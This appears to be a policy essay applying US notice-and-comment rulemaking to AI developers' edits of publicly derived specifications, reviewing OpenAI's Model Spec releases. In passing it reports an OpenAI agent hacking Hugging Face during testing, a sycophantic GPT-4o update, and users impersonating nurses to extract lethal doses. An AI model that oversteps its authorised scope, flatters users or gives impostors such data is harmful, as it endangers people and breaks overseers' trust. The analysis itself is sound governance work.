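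| What the developer does | Closest agency procedure | Cost and speed | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the original participants with new evidence or a changed text | Reopened comment period | Cheap if they agreed to further contact; one or two weeks | The original sample, minus those who don't reply |
| Puts one question to a new random sample | Supplemental notice on one issue | Moderate; a few weeks | A cross-section of the public, with few specialists |
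| Opens a comment window on the marked text | The comment stage of any of the three | Cheap to open, hard to predict how much there will be to read; at least 15 days | Whoever cares enough to write |
| Runs a new survey on the whole subject | Fresh proposal | Expensive; probably months | A cross-section of the public |

The original participants are the best people to ask whether the developer understood them, but those who reply the second time may differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people chose rule A over rule B. A year later, 75% of A's supporters reply but only 50% of B's. Even if nobody has changed their mind, support for A seems to have risen from 70% to 78% (525 of 675 replies). The developer can correct for this by giving the replies from B's supporters more weight, since it knows how everybody answered the first time. The results still won't include the views of people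 who started using the model after the first survey.

A new sample avoids both problems and suits an edit that introduces an option nobody has seen. With 400 people, the margin of error on one question is about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a clear majority. But the new participants have to learn the background from scratch.

An open comment window, like the short review in the draft rule, is for finding objections, and the number of comments it will draw is unpredictable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed rules that agencies took comments on after issuing them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), its report, gives a range from one comment to more than 120,000. Running a small survey at the same time as the comment window would show how many people share the objections.

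### Edits that cannot wait

Agencies can skip prior comment for good cause, but the three grounds for doing so are narrower than they sound. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, explains them in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). Prior comment is impracticable if waiting for it would stop the agency from doing its job in time. It is unnecessary if the rule is routine and of no consequence to the public, or if the agency has no discretion over the rule's content. It is contrary to the public interest only in the rare case where asking for comment would itself do harm. For instance, announcing a price freeze in advance would give sellers time to raise their prices.

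An AI developer could face a similar emergency. Suppose participants supported letting the model discuss drug doses with users who say they are nurses, and staff then discover that people are posing as nurses to learn lethal doses. Running a survey before fixing the problem would leave the gap open for weeks and tell more people about it. The developer should close the gap first, then consult. It would have a much weaker case for acting before consulting if the only urgency came from a release date it had set itself.

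Agencies have developed two procedures for issuing rules without prior comment. A direct final rule, used for routine matters, takes effect on a stated date unless somebody sends a significant objection. An interim final rule, used for urgent matters, usually takes effect at once. The agency asks for comments when it publishes the interim rule and later confirms, changes or withdraws it. ACUS recommends allowing at least 30 days for comments, and in most cases at least 60, then issuing a new final rule that responds to every significant comment.

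GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) reports that agencies issued about 35% of major rules (broadly, those with large economic effects) and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal between 2003 and 2010. GAO examined 123 of these major rules. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of the 77 they neither issued a follow-up rule nor answered any comments. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing condition for the new health insurance law and had drawn 4,627 comments. In *Kooritzky*, the Department of Labor likewise took comments after ending the substitution of foreign workers and never answered them.

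Comments seemed to matter when agencies issued follow-up rules. GAO found that agencies changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules they followed up on, most often in response to comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security removed two provisions on air cargo screening, which made the rule cheaper. But the figure may overstate the influence of comments, since an agency has more reason to issue a follow-up rule when it wants to change something.

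GAO's 2026 review covers 116 major interim rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies asked for comments on all but one. They issued final rules in 52 cases and documented how they had considered the comments in 49 of those. They issued no final rule in the other 64 cases, though some of these may have left little for a final rule to settle, because 30 of the 116 rules implemented a pandemic loan programme. The review isn't directly comparable with the 2012 count, which included rules that agencies had never labelled interim.

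### Whether asking afterwards is enough

The Supreme Court's *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020) concerned employers with religious or moral objections to covering contraception in their health plans. In 2017 federal departments issued interim rules that widened the exemption for these employers, and asked for comments on them. They then adopted final rules with only minor changes. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the departments had never published a proper proposal and had not kept an open mind.

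A trial court had blocked the rules, partly on notice-and-comment grounds, and the Third Circuit had affirmed, as the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) recounts. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the request for comments in the interim rules had given enough notice for the final ones, and that any error in the document's title would have been harmless. It also refused to consider whether the departments had been open-minded, because the Administrative Procedure Act contains no such test. The justices did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules before seeking comments.

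The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less likely to annul a rule issued without prior comment if the agency later takes comments and then issues a replacement. This gives agencies a reason to do both, but no court gives AI developers that reason. A developer could meet the standard in *Little Sisters* by collecting objections to an edit it had no intention of changing.

A developer that makes an urgent edit should publish its reasons and evidence the same day. If the details would help people misuse the model, it can give them to an outside reviewer and publish them once it has closed the gap. It should also promise to answer all significant objections by a fixed date, perhaps 60 days later, even if it leaves the edit unchanged.

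An expiry date is harder to get right. ACUS tells agencies to state one "if applicable" but does not ask them to set one. While ACUS was drafting its advice, *Comment from Government Member Alex Goodenough on Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking* (Goodenough, 2024) passed on the White House budget office's view that an expiry date was unnecessary. GAO's figures show how easily an interim rule can stay in place without anyone returning to it, which suggests that an expiry date is needed. But automatic expiry could be dangerous for a safety edit. If the developer missed its deadline in the nurse example, the model would start giving impostors information about lethal doses again.

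A sensible compromise would be to restore the old text if the developer misses the deadline on an ordinary edit, but to keep the new text of a safety edit and stop crediting the passage to the public. The developer could also delay training on an urgent edit until it has answered the objections. In the meantime it could use a filter or a system message, which is far easier to remove than something the model has learned.

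The urgent route also needs a limit on the purposes it can serve. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed. A developer could similarly claim urgency to loosen a rule that annoyed customers. The developer should have to name a specific harm that would happen while it waited, and losing customers to a competitor shouldn't count.

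### The cost of asking again

Judges have long worried about requiring too many rounds of comment. The Department of Transportation's memorandum repeats a warning that it would be absurd if an agency could learn from comments "only at the peril of starting a new procedural round of commentary". An agency that feared another round might ignore a good suggestion. A developer might likewise ignore a useful exception that participants point out, because adopting it could mean paying for another survey.

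The FAA's experience gives this objection some support. The second round delayed the wording on subcontractors by two years, and the FAA then adopted the same words it had proposed in 2002. But the FAA put its other changes into a final rule without waiting, and the second notice helped save the disputed wording in court.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from asking for comments. The first comment period closed in July 2002, and the FAA took about 17 more months to publish a final rule. Reading and answering comments presumably took part of that time, as did the agency's other work. California's privacy agency took less than three months from opening its second round to adopting its regulations. Two cases are too few to show how long a second round usually takes, but they suggest that it needn't take years.

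Agencies often avoid publishing proposals, but this may not be strong evidence of the burden, because Congress seems to have caused much of the hurry. In GAO's 2012 report, 92 of the major rules sampled relied on good cause. Of those, 36 had a legal deadline that agencies said left too little time, 31 had content that a law prescribed, and only 19 involved an emergency. Some rules fell into more than one group.

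The logical-outgrowth test already spares agencies a second round of comment on foreseeable changes. A developer can reduce the cost further by grouping its questions. If ten edits each need one question, it can ask all ten in a single quarterly survey of 400 people instead of recruiting ten samples. Some edits would have to wait up to three months, which is tolerable for most changes to tone or political balance.

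An agency that needs re-notice has to wait, but a developer has to wait only if it wants to credit the public with a change. The delay is therefore much less harmful for developers, but they may still find the credit too much trouble and stop consulting. So it seems better to keep the procedure simple for small questions than to demand a full survey each time.

### When the developer should have asked

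A developer will sometimes find out too late that an edit needed a consultation. When an agency makes this mistake, a court often annuls the rule (vacatur), and the earlier rule normally comes back into force. The court can instead send the rule back to the agency for repair but leave it in force in the meantime (remand without vacatur).

The D.C. Circuit's standard test for whether to annul a flawed rule comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over annual fees for companies that hold nuclear licences. The commission had not adequately explained why it exempted non-profit colleges from the fees but not certain businesses. The court considered how seriously this flaw called the commission's choice into doubt and how much disruption annulling the rule would cause. It left the rule in force because it thought the commission might well be able to justify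 its decision, and because annulling the rule would have meant refunding fees that the commission could probably never collect again.

The FAA received similar treatment in the repair-station case. It had not properly analysed how drug testing would affect small businesses, because it had wrongly decided that the rule regulated only the airlines and not their contractors. The court ordered the analysis but let enforcement continue because of the public's interest in aviation safety. This avoided disruption but left the FAA with little reason to hurry, and the FAA (2011) published its notice four years later.

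A developer could apply the test from *Allied-Signal* to its own omissions. Suppose it never asked participants about reporting users, but added a rule that the model reports those who repeat false medical claims. It should switch the reporting off at once, because the omission is serious, people may be suffering harm, and the change would affect little else. If the developer instead forgot to hold a short review on whether the model should correct claims that a user quotes from someone else, it could leave the new rule in place while it holds the review. It should set itself a deadline, given how long the FAA took.

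When a court annuls an amendment to a regulation, the old legal duties can return the same day. Restoring the old text of an AI specification has no such effect on a model that has already learned the new text. A developer that notices the omission before training can simply put the old sentence back, and since OpenAI usually writes its text up to three months ahead, it may have time to. After training, the developer has several options:

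- **Bring back the earlier model.** OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It is fast and undoes the change completely, but users also lose every improvement made since, and the developer must still have the earlier model.
- **Instruct the current model to follow the old passage.** A system message can do this within hours. The model may not follow it reliably, because its training now favours the new behaviour.
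- **Train the model again on the old text.** Because an edit also affects training data and evaluation, as McMullan and Frazier note, the developer would have to replace the examples it made from the new text and correct its graders.
- **Wait for the next model.** This is the cheapest option, but it leaves people with the unconsulted behaviour for months.

It is uncertain how completely retraining would remove behaviour learned from an edit. The effects of training on Anthropic's constitution persisted through Anthropic's later training, so this behaviour might persist too, although that later training wasn't designed to remove anything.

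The developer can check how much of the old behavior retraining has restored by running the three models on the same scenarios and grading all their answers against the old text. Suppose the model from before the edit complies in 180 of 200 scenarios, the model trained on the edit in 110, and the retrained model in 150. Retraining has then recovered 40 of the 70 lost scenarios, or 57%. The developer should keep working and publish that figure, because otherwise anyone reading the restored specification would assume that the model behaves as it used to.

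### Who could hear a complaint

A developer is unlikely to discover all of its own omissions, so others need a way to point them out. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that each AI company set up an internal court to interpret its specification. Users would press a button to flag a response they thought broke a fundamental rule, and the model could flag cases where it was unsure. An AI system would sort the complaints, looking for real ambiguities that affected many people. Five to seven full-time staff would choose which cases to hear and then decide them.

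The court would invite written arguments from the public, including philosophers, linguists, religious leaders and people affected by the case. It would then publish its ruling in plain language. The company would use the rulings as training examples and let its models consult them on similar questions. Darmon and Reed think people find it easier to respond to a specific case than to agree on broad principles, and they cite the difficulty of getting usable guidelines from Collective Constitutional AI.

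Darmon and Reed want the court inside the company partly because of the record of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. The board issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years. Each decision applied only to near-identical posts, Meta could reject the board's wider recommendations, and its well-known members worked part-time. Darmon and Reed also argue that judges need technical knowledge of the models, and that only the company can change a model to reflect a ruling.

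These are decent reasons for keeping the interpretation of a specification inside the company. They are much weaker when the complaint is that the developer failed to consult. A reviewer can decide that from the old text, the new text and the consultation record, without access to the model. There would also be far fewer cases, since each edit can raise the question only once while users have millions of conversations, so a small outside panel could probably handle them.

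Independence matters more here too, because the developer would be accused of breaking its own promise. The panel could hear complaints from former participants, users and advocacy groups within, say, 60 days of an edit. It wouldn't need the power to rewrite the specification. If the developer agreed in advance to accept the panel's decisions on whether it could still describe a passage as coming from public input, the panel would avoid the Oversight Board's problem of giving advice that the company can ignore.

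The internal court's rulings could create work for such a panel. If the court ruled that "be honest" allows white lies, and the company trained models on that ruling, the effect would be the same as an amendment. Inviting public arguments beforehand would give people some notice, as long as the invitation mentioned white lies.

### What the law could require

Congress or a state could try to make some of this compulsory, but the First Amendment would probably rule out a law that told a developer which values to restore. McMullan and Frazier compare such a law to a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The Supreme Court struck down the Florida law in 1974.

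A law requiring consultation before an edit would stop a company from changing its own published statement until it had asked other people, though it would not dictate any values. If a court treated the specification as fully protected speech, the government could struggle to defend the delay. The law would have a better chance if the court treated the specification as commercial speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days after an accident before soliciting victims. But McMullan and Frazier argue that AI constitutions go well beyond advertising, so a legislature shouldn't count on courts treating them as commercial speech.

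Requiring disclosure would be safer, since the government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements. A law could require any developer that credits the public for its specification to publish the questions it asked, the number of people who answered and a list of later edits. The law probably couldn't make the developer call the document "democratic" or "unrepresentative". The D.C. Circuit struck down part of a rule that forced manufacturers to say whether their products were "conflict free", and "democratic" and "unrepresentative" seem at least as loaded.

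The government has more freedom as a customer. McMullan and Frazier think it may refuse to buy models whose constitutions don't meet its specifications, so it could probably also prefer developers that keep a public record of their consultations and edits. That would influence only companies that want government contracts. A disclosure law would also miss some developers, because they could avoid it by never claiming that the public helped write their specifications.

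## Applying the test to real edits

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their edits for outsiders to try the procedure. The first step is to check whether an edit changes text that came from organised public input. If it does, outsiders can compare the edit with what participants saw and answered, estimate which responses it would change, and place it in a tier of the draft rule. If it doesn't, the exercise only illustrates what the developer would have to do before crediting the public with the new text.

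Most edits to the Model Spec can only serve as illustrations. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024. The February 2025 version was far longer, at 63 pages, and focused on customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. OpenAI credited "some modifications" in it to pilot studies, which is too vague to tie to any sentence. OpenAI has announced five releases since September 2025:

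| Release | Days since the previous one | Main edits | Credited to a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | | Authority order, agent principles, refusal style, political content | "Several" improvements |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Delusions and mania, "Respect real-world ties", authority of tool outputs | None |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Under-18 Principles | None |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | False premises, teenagers, capabilities and limits | None |
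| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Five values, context and memory, side effects, style | None |

OpenAI mentioned the survey only in its September 2025 release notes. It does not credit any survey in its note on the latest release, which is reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### From public statements to training principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic turned public statements into training principles after the vote and before adoption, so the logical-outgrowth test applies directly. Participants had submitted 1,127 statements, probably far more than a developer would want to train on. Shortening such a list requires omitting, merging or rewording statements, and a few invented examples show how much these edits can change.

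Suppose voters agree that "the AI should not give medical advice", and this becomes the principle "prefer the response that gives less medical advice". A response recommending one drug breaks the statement, but it satisfies the principle if the alternative recommends two. The edit turns the ban people voted for into a preference, much like changing "shall" to "should".

The researchers could reply that a model trained on thousands of such comparisons will give very little advice. That may be right, and they could check by grading the trained model's answers against the original statements. Their comparison with a model trained on a developer's own principles can't settle this, because it measures the difference between two sets of principles.

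Merging can change how much a concern counts. If the training method picks a principle at random for each comparison, ten similar statements about bias in a list of 100 come up 10% of the time. If the developer merges them into one principle, leaving a list of 91, it comes up about 1% of the time. Keeping all ten isn't obviously fairer, since it gives more weight to whichever concern people happened to submit most often, but nobody voted on the weights. Merging can also join ideas that conflict, such as honesty and kindness.

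Omissions are easier to foresee, but they can still go against the answers. If spread evenly, the 38,252 votes would average only about 34 per statement, so many results would be too uncertain to show a clear majority. A researcher could find a reason to keep or drop such a statement after seeing the numbers, so the developer should set the cut-off before the vote.

Under the draft rule, removing exact duplicates needs no new input as long as it doesn't change the weights much. A merger or rewording that significantly changes how some responses are judged needs at least a short review, in which participants see each principle beside the statements it replaced. If the developer drops a statement that most voters supported, it should publish the vote and its reason for dropping the statement, or ask participants again. A public table matching every statement to its principle would let outsiders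 judge each edit individually instead of relying on these general judgments.

### The edits credited to OpenAI's survey

LLMBase's summary of OpenAI's August 2025 announcement describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted text allows political content on any topic when it is "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". Participants had also supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI continued to restrict it because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting. They had also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred.

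LLMBase calls the political edit a clarification. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the Spec's line on the opinion spectrum was open to several readings. Under the old text, for example, graders might have disagreed about a user's request for a speech in favour of rent control, addressed to voters in general. The new text plainly allows it.

Whether participants should have anticipated the edit depends on the prompts they saw. They had good notice if one prompt asked for a persuasive speech and the four answers ranged from refusing to writing it. The edit also moves in the direction they wanted, though not as far. Courts usually let an agency adopt part of a proposal, as they did with the rule on railroad bridges. Under the federal test, OpenAI could therefore allow such speeches without asking for input again, and the draft rule would require only a short review.

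The restriction to broad audiences is harder to credit to the public. Participants wanted more freedom than it gives, and OpenAI justified it by a risk that the survey hadn't asked them to weigh, so OpenAI should present the restriction as its own decision. LLMBase says OpenAI "maintained" its restrictions, which suggests that the old text already ruled out tailored content. But if the old text was ambiguous, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity against the wishes of many participants and should say so.

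Rejecting a proposal leaves the text unchanged, so OpenAI owed participants its reasons but not a new consultation. If OpenAI later permits erotica, the 2025 survey would be weak support for the change, because participants ranked the answers without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. In February 2025, before OpenAI published any survey results, The Decoder had also reported plans for a "grown-up mode".

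More generally, those earlier plans make it hard to tell whether public input caused an edit. OpenAI's reviewers weighed participants' preferences alongside product and behaviour changes that were already under way. An edit can be foreseeable and popular even if staff were going to make it anyway. A developer could deal with this by writing down its planned changes before the survey opens.

OpenAI may also have meant to credit the public for its clearer language on confidential messages. The survey concentrated on value-sensitive subjects, so it seems poorly suited to showing how to protect a developer's instructions. OpenAI shouldn't attribute this edit to the public unless it can identify the prompts that led to it.

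OpenAI announced the survey results on 27 August and released the new text 16 days later. That is one day longer than California's minimum for a short review, but OpenAI had already described the changes as adopted. If OpenAI had posted the text with the changes marked and asked for objections, participants could have used those 16 days to correct any misreading of their rankings.

### The rest of the September release

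OpenAI did not credit the public with the other main edits in this release. One of them, a new authority order, put Root above System. Under the October 2025 text, a later message supersedes an earlier instruction at the same level. If the same rule applied before September, when the two levels were equal, a system message could have displaced a top-level provision. It no longer can, so the edit mainly restricts OpenAI itself.

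Under the October text, the model should also default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Moving a passage up to Root can therefore make the model more likely to do nothing, as well as making the passage harder to override. Survey participants had no reason to expect any of this. But the new order doesn't seem to have weakened a publicly derived passage, so a log entry is enough. The draft rule would require more if a passage from the pilot studies had been at the old top level and ended up at System.

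Under the principles for agents, the model should act within "an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" and control and communicate side effects. OpenAI compares the scope to a consultant's contract, with agreed actions, subgoals and costs. To limit side effects, the model should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Survey participants ranked written answers, so they had little reason to consider what a model may delete or buy. The principles are sensible, but OpenAI would need to consult the public again before saying that the public had shaped them.

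OpenAI also adopted a new refusal style, which it calls safe completion and expects to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. A user who asks about mixing dangerous chemicals might now get a warning and storage advice instead of a flat refusal. Participants had no notice of this edit, though they might well have liked it.

The new style also makes some of the survey's baseline answers out of date, which weakens the record for any later edit that relies on how people ranked refusals.

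### Companionship and teenagers

In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, with examples on emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

Its authority level is surprising. In the same version, OpenAI said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. It described root-level rules as mostly aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine the chain of command. Emotional reliance doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. An adult who wants an affectionate companion and understands what it is can't override the section.

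The survey hadn't asked participants to weigh emotional reliance, so they had little reason to expect a root-level rule about it. OpenAI didn't present the section as based on public input, so applying the test here is only an illustration. To present it that way, OpenAI would need to consult again and include people who use chatbots for company.

The test would apply properly if the section overrode something OpenAI had drawn from the survey. Suppose participants had favoured a very warm reply to someone who feels alone, OpenAI had written that preference into a user-level default, and the new section then forbade such replies. The default would keep its wording but no longer have the same effect. Outsiders can look for prompts of this kind in the survey data.

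The same release changed the treatment of tool outputs, such as the contents of a file that the model has opened. By default they have no authority. OpenAI "clarified" that the model may sometimes treat them as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Suppose a user asks the model to fix a bug, and a file in the project contains an instruction to run the tests first. If graders using the old text already wanted the model to follow that instruction, OpenAI's label is accurate. If they thought the model should ignore it, the edit is an amendment that participants who ranked chat answers wouldn't have anticipated.

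OpenAI also extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. On 3 October, 24 days before the new text appeared, it had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. OpenAI had a fair case for acting first on a matter of safety, but if it wanted to collect objections afterwards, it should have started when the model changed.

The Under-18 Principles, for users aged 13 to 17, followed in December. Among other things, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities and in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, and should encourage teenagers at risk to involve a trusted adult. OpenAI described the update as clarifying how existing safety rules apply to teenagers.

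This is probably accurate for sexual roleplay but less convincing for violence. Someone with only the old text could hardly have marked a 15-year-old's fantasy battle as a violation, so if the new section rules it out, that part is an amendment.

The October text named age as a reason for varying rules at system level, so a careful reader might have expected age-based rules, but courts wouldn't count that as notice because it wasn't a proposal. The new section is also only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't attribute it to public input. A consultation on the section should recruit teenagers and parents and ask them when a teenager's privacy matters more than involving an adult.

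### False premises

The August 2026 release looks minor. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified its guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers, and removed guidance for models that predate reasoning. Although OpenAI kept two of those models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, available to software developers when it retired them from ChatGPT that February, the removal needs no new public input because deleting guidance from the Spec doesn't retrain them.

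OpenAI also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks which crystals cure diabetes wrongly assumes that some do, and the model can correct the assumption, set out the evidence or play along. Criticism of pseudoscience was among the areas where participants disagreed most with the Spec in 2025. The changes credited to public input in September 2025 apparently included some in the section "Seek the truth together", where a rule on false premises would fit well. This may therefore be a real case in which the developer later edited a passage drawn from public input and called the edit a clarification.

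Participants had some notice if they ranked answers about pseudoscience, but which answers they preferred matters more here. If the new text has the model correct the premise outright, the edit follows their wishes if most wanted blunter corrections, but contradicts them if most preferred a response that set out the evidence and let the user decide. Grading the survey's responses under the old and new texts would help show which is true.

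OpenAI would also have to explain why the record is still valid, since it published the results 356 days before this release and its refusal style had changed by then. If the passage was publicly derived, the edit needs at least a short review. It would need no new input if graders already agreed under the old text, but it would need a new consultation if it contradicts most participants' rankings.

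### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 because it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The rewrite could make later edits harder to assess, since graders are more likely to disagree about what "care" requires than about whether a model followed a specific rule. But Mowshowitz thinks the Spec still consists of rules of action, and found it similar to the old one in practice.

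Infobae reports that OpenAI thinks the old document already contained the five values, and that it regrouped the text to explain the reasons behind it. Regrouping passages, or calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", requires no new public input if each passage keeps its meaning and authority level.

The principle on side effects moved to a different level. Mowshowitz disliked the move, but he reported an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it changed nothing in practice given what users could already do.

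Graders can test this by applying the old text to a case where a user tells the model to clear space on a shared drive and not to report what it deletes. The move makes a difference in this case if they insist that the model disclose the deletions, but not if they accept the lack of a report because the user agreed to it.

The other people who use the drive haven't agreed to anything. Side effects often affect people outside the conversation, so a consultation should include them as well as the people giving instructions. Those outsiders might also have expected the opposite change. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the rewrite followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

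The new text is strict in one respect. A root-level instruction requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. OpenAI never credited the public with the principle on side effects, so it could move the principle to a different level with a log entry that stated the change. OpenAI would need a new consultation to call the new version publicly derived.

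A new section, "Consider context carefully", covers memory and past conversations. The 2025 text already let a user's history override the weakest defaults. Infobae explains that under the new text, a model comparing job offers can consider that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it. Survey participants judged isolated prompts and had no reason to think that OpenAI was deciding how to use people's history, so OpenAI would need to ask about this separately.

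OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks the form of an answer should suit each person's language, culture and preferences. Mowshowitz objects that this included two user-level sections, on loving humanity and being curious, that weren't about style. He is probably right about that. The effect of removing them is less certain, because he says the ideas haven't entirely disappeared, and Newsroom America reports that the new value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Grading a correct but cold reply to a bereaved user under the old and new texts would help show whether the deletion matters.

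OpenAI kept one of its firmer rules, that the model should address questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. Participants' rankings in the 2025 survey agreed closely with the Spec on objectivity, which gives the rule some support.

Mowshowitz noticed a subtler change in how OpenAI describes the purpose of root-level rules. The 2025 description included preventing acts that "cause direct physical harm to people". The new description puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. The 2025 description was in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, so rewriting it may not change the verdict on any response. The change could still influence which rules OpenAI puts at root level in future.

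OpenAI can also change a model's style without editing the Spec. On the day of the rewrite it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, according to Releasebot, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers.

### Whether a consultation fits between releases

A 15-day review would have fit into every gap between these releases. A 45-day comment period would have filled the first gap, and a 60-day review would have fit only into the gaps of 72 and 243 days. A full survey probably takes months, so OpenAI could have comfortably completed one only between December 2025 and August 2026.

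The burden would still have been modest. Across the five releases, the only edits that clearly or possibly affected text derived from public input were those on political content, confidential messages and false premises, plus whatever else OpenAI meant by "several other improvements". OpenAI could have published the other edits without consulting anyone, as long as it didn't credit them to the public.

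Consulting after publication can still be useful if it happens before training. CNA reports that OpenAI is still exploring new ways to train models on the values in the October 2026 text. OpenAI invited opinions with that release, after closing an earlier form, *The Model Spec Feedback*. People would find it easier to respond if OpenAI marked the changes and set a deadline, and more worthwhile if it promised to answer serious objections.

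### The verdicts

OpenAI can adopt any edit marked "illustration" with only a log entry. For those edits, the verdict describes what OpenAI would need to do before crediting the public with the new text.

| Edit | Does the test apply? | Should participants have anticipated it? | Do their answers oppose it? | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging or rewording public statements | Yes | Only if the organisers explained how they would convert statements | Unclear where statements conflict | Short review if an important verdict changes | Graders reach the same verdicts under both texts |
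| Omitting a popular statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Publish the vote and the reason, or ask again | A vote too close to show a majority |
| Allowing political content for a broad audience | Yes | Yes, if a prompt raised it | No | Short review | No prompt raised it |
| Restricting that permission to broad audiences | Yes | Yes, if the answers varied by audience | Yes, for many participants | OpenAI's own decision, with reasons | The old text already ruled out tailored content, so nothing changed |
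| Confidential messages | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No public credit yet | A record of the prompts behind the edit |
| New authority order | Illustration | No | Not asked | New consultation | A publicly derived passage became weaker, so the test applies |
| Agent principles | Illustration | No | Not asked | New consultation | Survey prompts about a model's actions |
| Refusal style | Illustration | No | Unclear | New consultation | Participants had compared both styles |
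| "Respect real-world ties" | Illustration | No | Unclear | New consultation | It overrides a publicly derived passage, so the test applies |
| Authority of tool outputs | Illustration | No | Not asked | New consultation | Graders already agreed under the old text |
| Under-18 Principles | Illustration | No | Unclear | New consultation with teenagers and parents | The old text already required the same refusals |
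| False premises | Possibly | Yes, if they ranked answers about pseudoscience | Depends on which way the edit goes | Short review at least | Most rankings oppose it, or graders already agreed |
| Side effects moved to user level | Illustration | No | Not asked | New consultation | No response gets a different verdict |
| Context and memory | Illustration | No | Not asked | New consultation | Survey prompts that included past conversations |
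| Deleting the sections on humanity and curiosity | Illustration | No | Unclear | New consultation | The value of care covers the same ground |
| New description of root-level rules | Illustration | No | Not asked | No new input | OpenAI rewrites a root-level rule to match it |
| Regrouping and renaming | Illustration | Makes no difference | Not asked | No new input | A passage changes level or meaning in the move |
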